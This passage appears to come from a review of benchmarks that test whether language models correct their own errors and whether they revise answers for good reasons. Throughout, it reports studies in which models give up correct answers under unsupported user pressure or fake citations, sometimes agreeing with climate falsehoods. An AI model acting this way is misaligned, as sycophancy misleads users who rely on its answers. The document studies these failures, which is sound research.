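| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 51.1% |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.5% |

Claude repaired the largest share of its errors on HotpotQA, yet it would gain only 0.2 percentage points there, compared with almost 19 on GPQA, mostly because it had fewer errors to repair on HotpotQA.

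The gain on GPQA is also suspicious. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would give 25%, but the models in CorrectBench averaged only 18.6% before revision. Many of the first replies probably failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong option, such as not stating an answer in the required format. If so, a second attempt could count as a correction merely because it used that format.

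Liu and Meng tested seven newer models on maths problems and on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. Only o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate when they revised their answers without help, by 3.4 and 0.6 points respectively. The accuracy of o4-mini stayed the same, and the other four models, including GPT-5, became less accurate. The models that lost accuracy had error introduction rates above about 0.5%, and the others had lower rates.

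The rate at which a model changes right answers to wrong ones is easy to alter. When a prompt told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, that rate fell from 2% to zero, and a net loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in a single round, so the loss evidently built up over several. The new prompt made the model more careful about changing its answers but hardly better at fixing wrong ones. A benchmark that reported only net gain would still have shown a big improvement in self-correction.

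### Planted errors

Many tests insert a known error into a conversation and observe whether the model corrects it. Errors that models make on their own are harder to use because they differ from model to model, and strong models make few of them on many question sets.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used this method to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to notice errors. Each error appears in two versions of a conversation. In one, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the model continues a reply of its own that already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains the same wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without comment when the error was its own, but politely explained that the answer is 2 when the error was the user's.

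Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's message) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 15% when it is in the model's own message, its blind spot is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. A model that does equally badly in both cases has a blind spot of 0%, so researchers should report both accuracies alongside the blind spot.

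The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real errors by language models. Fourteen open models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. They could correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this gap.

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on errors in its own message rose from 12% to 87%, close to the 84% it reaches in the mode where it reasons at length before answering. Training is the likely cause of the blind spot. In five common sets of training examples, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large sets of reasoning written by models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the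 other. Llama 3.1 8B lost about three quarters of its blind spot after training on only 5,306 examples of this kind of reasoning.

Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and one of them was slightly better at correcting errors in its own message (92%) than in the user's (89%). The average of 64.5% therefore doesn't describe reasoning models well.

Tsui's test also differs from a conversation in where the model makes the correction. In the test, the model has to interrupt its own unfinished message to correct the error. When a user asks a model to check an earlier answer, the model corrects its finished message in a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where the model resumes writing. A conversation test could place the error in a finished reply and follow it with a neutral request to check the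 answer.

*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 conversations in which an assistant uses software tools for a user, with errors planted in both sides' messages. In the critique task, a model diagnoses errors in someone else's conversation. In the self-reflection task, it has to detect and repair tool-use mistakes presented as its own. The twelve models tested found users' errors reliably but struggled with the assistant's, and they did much worse at self-reflection than at critique. Part of this drop may come from having to repair the error as well as diagnose it.

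A test in which every conversation contains an error rewards a model that always claims to have found one. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), another tool-use benchmark, therefore mixes in conversations without errors. Measuring the error introduction rate requires such error-free conversations.

It is debatable whether a planted error counts as the model's own. One argument for counting it is that a model normally has access to its earlier replies only as text in the conversation. If a tester changes a number in one of them, the model has no record of having written something else. The altered reply also appears in the conversation as the model's work, so the model has to handle it like any other reply.

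The main argument against planting errors is that they are likely to be easier to correct than natural ones, because the model usually would not have made them itself. Suppose a tester changes "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54". A model that knows the right product only has to notice the discrepancy, but one that wrote 54 because it miscalculated may well miscalculate again when it checks. Similarly, a model that misunderstands floating bodies will judge its answer about the pebble by the same mistaken idea.

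Tsui collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% figure as a property of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models miss their own errors in everyday use.

A comparison by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, suggests the same. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or removing an essential detail. One edit changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database into one to delete all users. They also collected answers that real users had complained about. Without being told what was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the inserted errors and 70% of the problems users had raised. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed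 43% and 26%. The figures for user complaints are rough, because the judge that decided whether a complaint had been resolved agreed poorly with a human (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Neither set consisted of the revising model's own mistakes.

Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on where the tester places it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work by Li in which the chance of a correction did not steadily rise or fall as errors were embedded more deeply in the reasoning.

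Finally, a model can notice an error without repairing it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) separately records when an error begins, when the model visibly recognises it, and when the model recovers. In one example, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there in the next step. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to continue.

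Recognising a failure seems to help a model avoid it later only if the model also identifies where and why it happened. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested whether agents could tell that an earlier attempt had failed, at which step, and why. Almost all of them identified the failure, but this did not predict whether they would avoid it later. Agents that named the right step but gave the wrong reason did worse than the others, and only those that got all three right did significantly better. A test that measures only whether a model notices an error would miss these differences.

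### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares revision with and without help on the same problems. It uses natural answers instead of planted errors, and includes essays as well as questions with a single right answer. Its 1,000 problems cover eleven domains, the largest being mathematics (32%), the humanities and social sciences (19%) and law (14%). They come from South Korean university exams, the California bar exam, Stanford maths and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

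GPT-4.1 grades every reply against the problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from the institutions that set the questions, but for most problems, language models drafted them from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 criteria and judged 96% of them appropriate.

A model writes up to five replies to each problem, a first answer and four revisions. In the unaided condition, the user asks for an improvement without saying what is wrong, and the model may decide that no more changes are needed. In the guided condition, the user's next message describes the criteria that the last reply failed to meet. The main score is the percentage of problems on which a reply meets every criterion:

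| Model | First answer | Unaided, fifth reply | Guided, second reply | Guided, fifth reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 74.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Unaided revision made almost no difference. The largest gain among the 34 models was 2.6 points, and many models got slightly worse. With guidance, most of the larger models came close to a perfect score, and the ranking changed. GPT-5 gave the second-best first answers, but with guidance it scored well below Claude Opus 4.1 and o3-mini, whose first answers had scored lower. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the two conditions is still worth explaining.

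The low starting scores are partly due to the strict rule. A reply that had a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The rule can also hide changes between rounds, since a reply that already fails one criterion can fail three more without affecting the score.

This seems to have happened with DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues report how many of its correct results stayed correct in each round. They appear to have counted individual criteria, because 45.3% of results were correct at the start, when only 8.1% of replies were perfect. In the first revision, 2.6% of all results went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, which gives an introduction rate of 5.7% and a correction rate of 2.6%. In the second revision, these rates were 43% and 14%. Over the two revisions, the share of correct results fell to 33.1%, while the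 share of perfect replies rose slightly to 8.6%. Because the rates changed so much between revisions, a prediction that assumes constant rates, like the 83.3% above, may fail after a single round.

DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned about 70% less in its revisions than in its first answer. In a probability problem, it tried several approaches at first, but by the third reply it was mostly confirming that its solution was consistent and needed no substantial changes. Other models often stopped revising early too, typically around the third or fourth reply. Making Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer improved all of its replies but did not much increase the gains from one reply to the next.

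Results varied by subject. Without help, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both improved little in mathematics. GPT-5 improved in mathematics but little in law. An average over all subjects therefore hides some real self-correction.

### Feedback that gives away the answer

In the guided condition, the feedback comes from the grading key, and the grader checks the next reply against the same key. If the user tells the model that its answer failed to mention that a sunken pebble displaces only its own volume, the model can add that sentence without understanding why the water level falls. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 98.4% shows that it can carry out specific requests without undoing its earlier work. This is useful, since about 10% of the queries in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations ask for some kind of revision. But the score is weak evidence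 that the model can work out what a correction implies. It also doesn't measure how the model responds to false or empty objections, because the guided condition contains none.

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the complete checklist without saying which criteria their answers had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by its fifth reply, compared with 31.3% without the checklist and 94.7% when it was told the unmet criteria. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 48.2%, 4.6% and 69.7%. For both models, most of the benefit of guidance came from seeing the criteria rather than from being told which ones they had failed.

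Lee and colleagues conclude that models can revise their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably true of calculation errors, which a model could find by checking its work. But the checklist for an essay question may include a point that the question doesn't ask for and that a knowledgeable person might also leave out. The unaided score therefore combines failure to find errors with failure to guess what the examiner wanted. A fairer test of unaided self-correction would score only criteria that someone could derive from the question.

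In the partly guided condition, the user gives feedback on only some of the criteria. Lee and colleagues chose half, rounded down, so for a problem with nine criteria the model may receive feedback on four and must find any problems with the other five itself. The models dealt well with the points they were told about but still struggled with the rest. Scoring the two groups of criteria separately largely resolves the objection about leaked answers, because the user never mentions the withheld criteria.

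However, the withheld criteria may be unrelated to the supplied ones. Learning that an essay lacks a definition doesn't help a model notice that the essay also misdates a treaty. A better test would withhold points that follow from the feedback. For example, the user could say that the sunken pebble displaces only its own volume, and the grader would check whether the model also changes its conclusion about the water level.

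Feedback can reveal less than this and still be useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote comments at three levels: one explains how to fix the error, one only identifies the problem, and one only states that the answer is wrong. Even the last gives away the answer to a true-or-false question, and a model that has been told three of four options are wrong can simply pick the fourth.

In *ToolCritic* (2025), human graders compared how Claude 3 Sonnet revised its replies after different amounts of help. With full feedback, 27% of the revisions became correct and another 27% improved. When the model only reflected on its own work, 14% became correct and 11% improved. When the feedback only named the error, the figures were 11% and 4%, so naming the error alone did not help. The percentages suggest that each group had only about 40 replies, so the difference between the last two conditions could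 easily be chance.

### Why models fail to use good feedback

The feedback in RefineBench can nearly contain the answer, whereas *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the final answer hidden. Five models had up to ten attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 mini could see the right answer and often a full solution, and after every wrong answer it explained the error and how to proceed. A filter removed the final answer from its explanation but left the intermediate steps, so the feedback still gave the models a lot of help.

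The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback. On AIME, a high-school maths competition, even the best models stopped 15 to 25 percentage points short. Good explanations still helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But AIME has just 30 problems, so this is a difference of eight problems.

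Accuracy could not fall in this experiment because the models revised only wrong answers, so the error introduction rate in the formula was zero. Ten attempts would also solve some problems by luck, and comparing the results with ten fresh attempts without feedback would show how much the explanations added.

Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that the strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, never solved. In most cases the feedback was clear and accurate, but the model failed to apply it. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options, even after being told those options were wrong. Forbidding earlier wrong answers and making the replies more random helped, but the models still fell short. The researchers found no sign that overconfidence or familiarity with the subject caused the failures.

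Different models also failed on different questions, which suggests that the questions alone were not the cause. By contrast, *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. Programming may be different because running a program gives exact information about what failed.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how feedback fails. The researchers used logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid, such as who lives in each house and what they drink. After each attempt, a program lists up to four wrong cells with their correct values, for example that the name in House 1 is Eric and not Alice. The researchers measure how many right cells stay right, how many of the listed cells the model corrects, and how many of the other wrong cells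 it corrects by reasoning further.

Suppose a grid has 30 cells, with 20 right and 10 wrong, and the feedback names four of the wrong ones. The model keeps 19 of the right cells, fixes three of the four it was told about, and fixes one of the other six. It has preserved 95% of its correct work, accepted 75% of the feedback, and corrected 17% of the errors it was not told about. The number of right cells rises from 20 to 23, but you could not tell from that total that the model had ignored a correction containing the answer.

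In ten-round conversations, three small models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But they accepted less of the feedback as the conversation went on, and their correction rate for cells the feedback didn't name eventually fell below 10%. This is the clearest evidence here that applying a correction and working out its consequences are separate skills. However, the largest models in the study had only 70 billion parameters, and the models in these conversations were much smaller.

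Old mistakes in the conversation seem to be part of the problem. When Choi and colleagues removed everything except the puzzle, the latest attempt and the latest feedback, the models kept fewer of their correct cells, but two of the three corrected more of the cells the feedback hadn't identified. The researchers suspect a long history makes a model more likely to copy what it wrote before.

They also edited the wrong passage in the model's reply directly, deleted whatever depended on it, and let the model continue from there. Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 10% of a set of difficult science questions, and had solved 46% after nine rounds of ordinary feedback. It solved 61% when it received the edited reply in a new message, and 69% when the edited reply replaced the original. Because the edit makes part of the correction for the model, these last two figures don't measure how well it takes a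 correction in conversation. They do suggest that the model often failed to find where to apply a correction, and that its earlier mistakes then interfered.

Fifteen researchers who used a larger model to summarise papers had similar trouble. They complained that when they gave corrections in ordinary chat messages, the model repeated mistakes they had already pointed out, changed passages they hadn't mentioned, and undid edits they had accepted.

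## How can a test tell a justified change of mind from giving in?

All the feedback in RefineBench's guided condition was accurate, so a model could do well by accepting whatever the user said. The same habit would make it drop right answers whenever a user doubted them. Dropping them is the main form of *sycophancy*, giving a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. The opposite fault is *stubbornness*, keeping an answer despite good evidence against it. A test that measures only one of these faults tends to reward the other.

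To measure both, a tester has to vary whether the model's first answer is right and what kind of challenge follows it. A sound challenge gives a good reason to change the answer. An unsound challenge offers a faulty argument, or simply asserts that another answer is right. An empty challenge, such as "Are you sure?", gives neither a reason nor an alternative. This makes six cases, each with its own best response:

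| First answer | Sound challenge | Unsound challenge | Empty challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Change to the answer the reason supports | Reject the reason, though the answer still needs fixing | Check again and fix the error if the check reveals it |
| Right | Rare: change if the evidence is strong, even though it misleads | Keep the answer | Check again and keep the answer |

Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no and the tester scores only the final answers. A model that never changes its answer is right only when its first answer was right, while one that always changes is right only when its first answer was wrong. In practice, first answers are rarely split evenly between right and wrong. If a tester challenges every answer of a model that starts out 90% right, never changing scores 90% and always changing scores 10%. The more accurate a model's first answers are, the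 more such a test rewards it for ignoring the user.

### What makes a revision warranted?

Scoring the final answer judges a change by its outcome. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a revision is instead warranted if the support available at the time justified it, whether or not the new answer is right. A model has no access to the answer key, so judging it by the outcome would score it on information it couldn't have used.

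The two standards usually agree, but not always. Suppose a model correctly says that a certain bridge opened in 1932, and the user pastes in a page from the city's official history that misprints the year as 1934. If the model had only a weak basis for its first answer, changing to 1934 is warranted, yet an outcome score would count the change as a failure. If the model instead starts with 1934 and the user says, "I don't know much about bridges, but 1932 sounds nicer," an outcome score would count a switch to 1932 as a correction, although the model had no reason to change its answer.

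A test can use probability theory to determine how much evidence justifies a change of mind. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives A an 80% chance of being right. A source that is right 90% of the time then says B. The probability that B is right and the source is correct is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that A is right and the source is mistaken is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance of B is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, so the model should switch. If the source were right only 60% of the time, the chance of B would be about 27%, and the model should keep its answer. With two options, and if the source's mistakes are independent of the model's, switching makes sense exactly when the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its original answer.

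The same challenge can therefore justify a change of mind in one model and not in another. A model that is rightly 97% sure of A should stay with it even when the 90% source disagrees. Shapira and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an ideal for judging revisions, because in an ordinary conversation nobody knows either number. A tester can mostly avoid the problem by using clear cases, such as a worked proof on one side and a bare assertion on the other.

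### What happens after "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied empty challenges as a case of conversational repair. They gave five models about 5,100 maths word problems. Roughly half had no sensible answer. For example, one was to work out how many crayons Faye has if she puts −6 crayons in each of 16 rows.

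After each answer, the researchers tried three follow-ups, each in a separate conversation. In one, they asked, "Are you sure?" In another, they repeated the model's answer and asked whether it was sure the answer was correct. In the third, they asked, "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was realistic but not the answer to any of the solvable problems.

The results for the solvable problems were as follows, with ranges covering the three follow-ups:

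| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o hardly ever gave up a right answer, but it also repeated 72% to 73% of its wrong ones. The DeepSeek model corrected most of its errors but lost roughly ten right answers for every error it corrected. It had solved 95% of the problems at first, so it started with about 2,390 right answers and only about 125 errors. Some of these losses may come from the scoring, which looked for a number in a marked box and could have counted a plain "Yes, I'm sure" as wrong.

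The correction rates for the best models are based on very few cases. Claude's percentages are consistent with a total of 51 wrong answers, of which it corrected between 6 and 12, depending on the follow-up.

Lachenmaier and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern stubborn, but their experiment can't establish stubbornness in the sense used here, because none of the follow-ups contained any evidence. A model that repeats a wrong sum after "Are you sure?" has failed to find its own error, much the same failure RefineBench found in its unaided condition. A test of stubbornness would need the user to point out the mistake.

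When the first answer is wrong, a user who suggests 36 is right to doubt it but wrong about its replacement. In this situation, Mistral replaced 79% of its wrong answers to solvable problems with new wrong ones. Claude was more vulnerable on the unsolvable problems. It withdrew between 34% and 46% of its numerical answers to them after the first two follow-ups, but only 13% after the suggestion of 36. It gave 36 as the answer for 1,127 of the unsolvable problems, while GPT-4o gave this answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

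Merely mentioning a number therefore has its own effect. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) isolated this effect by asking small open models short factual questions and varying the follow-up. Some follow-ups asked the model to answer again or agreed with it. Others called the answer wrong without offering another, and others named a right or wrong answer, with or without calling the model's answer wrong. Naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Calling the answer wrong without offering another led models to change right answers but rarely to correct wrong ones.

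If a test always names the right answer, it can't distinguish a model that recognises a good correction from one that copies the last answer it was given. On 81 questions, Qwen2.5-7B had given a wrong answer and kept it when asked once more. Further requests to try again fixed two of these errors, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but suggesting plausible wrong answers also turned many right answers wrong. On two of the question sets, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's wording exactly in 70% to 91% of the answers they corrected. The tester could suggest wrong answers on comparable questions, with the same wording used to suggest right ones, or explain the error without giving the answer, as Jiang and colleagues did.

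### Does it matter who makes the claim?

Shapira and colleagues tested how models respond to the same wrong claim from different sources. They gave four recent models multiple-choice exam questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. Depending on the version, the sentence attributed this view to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

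Credible sources moved the models much more than users did. The higher the past accuracy the prompt stated for a source, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer was more likely to side with the source. Still, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from a user than when it came from a neutral third party.

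In some versions, the researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's mistaken belief still swayed them about as much. This counts against the idea that models give in only to please whoever is reading. However, training could have produced a general habit of agreeing with users that persists even when the prompt says the user won't see the answer.

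In another comparison, half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and for these the added claim endorsed the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted users' claims 21% of the time and those of credible sources 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. An ordinary sycophancy test would have ranked Opus 5 far ahead without showing that it also rejected nearly three quarters of the claims from credible sources. Who made the claim affected Sonnet 5's answers more, since its two rates differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

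These averages combine true and false claims, so they don't show how many useful corrections Opus 5 rejected. Opus 5 may also have been more certain of its first answers, in which case it needed stronger evidence to change them. If so, the problem on the questions it got wrong would be overconfidence in its first answers rather than how it weighs what people tell it.

Shapira and colleagues recognised that differences in confidence could explain the gap between models, so they also varied the instructions given to a single model. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user made models less likely to adopt the user's claims, but also less likely to adopt claims from credible sources, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two drops were closely correlated across the frontier models (0.87). The prompts seem to have made the models generally more reluctant to change their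 answers, but not much better at judging when they should.

The researchers found the same link inside two small open models. They used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and set those 1,000 to zero. The models then gave in to users less and performed almost as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, including true ones. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so the two behaviours appear to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

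### Tests that cover part of the grid

Many tests challenge only correct answers. UNESCO and University College London used this design for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers. Some models agreed with falsehoods, such as the claim that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points for all 15 models.

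About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all the models' right answers. If 35 out of 100 answers changed, about 28 changed at the first objection. The figure also doesn't mean that simple disagreement is more persuasive than fabricated evidence, because if the objections came one after another, the later ones were tried only on answers that hadn't already changed.

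A model clearly should not give way to simple disagreement about well-established science. Fabricated evidence is a harder case, because a model may be unable to tell a skilfully invented study from a real one. One unfamiliar study should still not change its answer on a question as thoroughly studied as the role of carbon dioxide. It might be enough on an obscure question, and a tester who counts every change as sycophancy would then penalise a reasonable response. Accuracy could only fall in this design, so a model that ignored every user would have scored highest.

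*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) includes both correct and flawed work. It has 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. The researchers automatically generated student solutions and had thirteen models check them. When a solution was correct, the student insisted that it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key had all got a different result. When a solution contained an error, the student asked only, "Is my work correct?"

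The models named the first wrong step in 90.4% to 100% of the flawed solutions. Their rates of rejecting correct solutions varied far more, from 1.6% to 50.0%, counting only problems that the model had solved by itself in a separate run. So in this test, a model could solve a problem and find errors in flawed solutions, yet still fail to defend a correct one.

Some of these rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure. The test included no neutral questions about correct work, so a model that finds fault with everything would look the same as one that gives in to the student. It also included no student who insisted that flawed work was right. The student's message was more than a bare assertion, since an answer key is normally good evidence. But the model had much better evidence than a report of what the key said, because it had the full solution and could check every step.

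Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, challenged both right and wrong answers. Six older models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the user then claimed the opposite of each model's answer. On average, the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of all trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. Jittham takes this as proof that the changes were harmful. People do only slightly better than chance at this task, so a user's unsupported opinion gives little reason to change an answer in either direction.

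The shares look different when divided by the number of answers that could change in each direction. OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong in 18.0% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%, but o3 had more right answers to begin with. When asked only once, o3 was right on 73.5% of the reviews and GPT-4.1 on 56.0%, so each dropped about a quarter of its right answers. By the same calculation, o3 changed about a quarter of its wrong answers and GPT-4.1 about 6%, so o3 was no more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. These are rough estimates, partly because Jittham's figures don't fit together well. The average shares imply that accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, but the reported fall is 6.3.

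### When pressure and evidence disagree

A test can also combine an unsupported claim with contrary evidence. CoPE-Bench, used in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presents each question in six versions. One is neutral. Two add a claim by the user, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Two add a passage, which supports the model's first answer in one and contradicts it in the other. The sixth combines a wrong claim by the user with a passage that supports a third answer.

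Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the supplied passage names Melbourne and the user insists on Sydney. A reply of "Sydney" shows that the model followed the user, "Melbourne" that it followed the passage, and "Canberra" that it kept its own answer. The benchmark treats "Melbourne" as correct and counts "Canberra" as stubborn. With only two possible answers, the tester couldn't tell whether the model had kept its own answer or followed the side that agreed with it.

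In this combined version, the small model Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 44.0% of cases and the user in 22.5%. In the remaining third, it kept its first answer or gave another.

The Canberra example also shows a weakness of using deliberately false passages, some of which are just a short note stating the wrong option. A model with good reason to trust its own answer may be right to reject an unsourced note. CoPE-Bench therefore measures whether a model uses the text it is given, which is valuable when that text is more recent than the model's training, but not whether the model should believe the text. The benchmark also leaves out questions that the model initially got wrong, so it cannot measure how often a passage helps a model correct an error.

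He and colleagues used it to test a way of reducing both faults at once. The model first marks which words in a prompt are pressure from the user and which are relevant information. The method then makes the model pay less attention to the pressure and more to the information as it writes its answer. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the passage in 58.2% of cases in the combined version and the user in 5.5%. The trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found with simple prompts is therefore avoidable, at least when the pressure and the evidence are in separate sentences. Real users often mix the two, for example by giving a good argument angrily.

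### How the script shapes the score

The wording of a challenge can affect a test's result as much as the property being tested. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark. SycEval challenges a model either in advance, alongside the question, or after it has answered. Each challenge comes in four strengths. The weakest is a plain objection, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, an invented justification and finally a fake citation. SycEval reported that models gave in more often to objections made in advance. On maths questions, the rates were 61.75% in advance and 56.52% afterwards, but there was no significant difference on medical questions.

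At the two weakest strengths, only the advance script named an alternative answer. An objection made before the model has answered has to name one, while a later objection can just say that the model's answer is wrong. The comparison therefore mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer.

Gupta and colleagues separated them by adding the missing script, an objection after the model's answer that also names another answer. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the one the user was promoting. The effects below are in percentage points, and a positive timing effect means that models followed the user more when the objection came first:

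| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When both scripts named an answer, the timing effect was the opposite of SycEval's in three of the five cases. The free-answer results for Llama are especially convincing because they vary with the strength of the objection. Naming an answer added 49.5 points at the weakest strength and 47.5 at the next, but made little difference at the two strongest, where SycEval's script already named one. Part of the naming effect is expected, since a model that hasn't been given an alternative has to find it by itself.

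The audit used small open models, while SycEval tested larger commercial ones, so the audit's results can't be used to correct SycEval's original figures. But they show that SycEval's benchmark could not support its conclusion about timing.

An instruction meant only to make grading easier can affect the result. Gupta and colleagues told models to reply with just the letter of their answer. Placing this instruction in the first question instead of the objection made Qwen2.5-3B give in more often, by 19.0 points, and Qwen3-4B less often, by 7.8 points. Both models had answered the same 36 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. But the two instructions were worded slightly differently, which may have contributed. If a benchmark uses one script for every model, another equally reasonable script could rank the models differently.

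Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to SycEval in *FIGS*, which is that it labels every change of answer as sycophancy and so does not separate justified changes from giving in. This is only partly fair. SycEval does call both kinds of change sycophantic, but it reports changes towards the right answer as "progressive" and changes away from it as "regressive".

However, that division depends on the outcome, and SycEval invents the user's reasons even when the user is right. A model that accepts a fake citation for a true answer has made a progressive change for a bad reason. Calling this sycophancy is defensible if the model could have recognised the citation as worthless. SycEval doesn't include users with good arguments, so it can't measure whether a model is persuaded by one when it should be.

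FIGS, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, has separate rules for responding to pressure and to new evidence. In their example, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that there is no evidence of intent. The model should keep its position if the leader says only "I need you to take my side", but change it if the leader then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to the sabotage. Rejecting good evidence breaks a rule, as does giving in to pressure.

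The benchmark scores sympathy separately, so a model can acknowledge the leader's frustration without losing marks for agreeing. In any test of pushback, a grader could easily mistake "I can see why you're upset" for a concession. FIGS also gives each conversation one overall sycophancy score, which can worsen if the model is too compliant or too rigid. A reader has to check which rules the model broke to tell which failure occurred.

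### Two rates instead of one

Two numbers would give a clearer result. The *warranted revision rate* is how often the model adopts the answer that the evidence supports when there is enough evidence for a change. The *unwarranted revision rate* is how often the model changes its answer when there isn't enough evidence. A perfect model would have a warranted rate of 100% and an unwarranted rate of 0%. Both rates are 0% for a model that never changes its answer and 100% for one that always follows the user.

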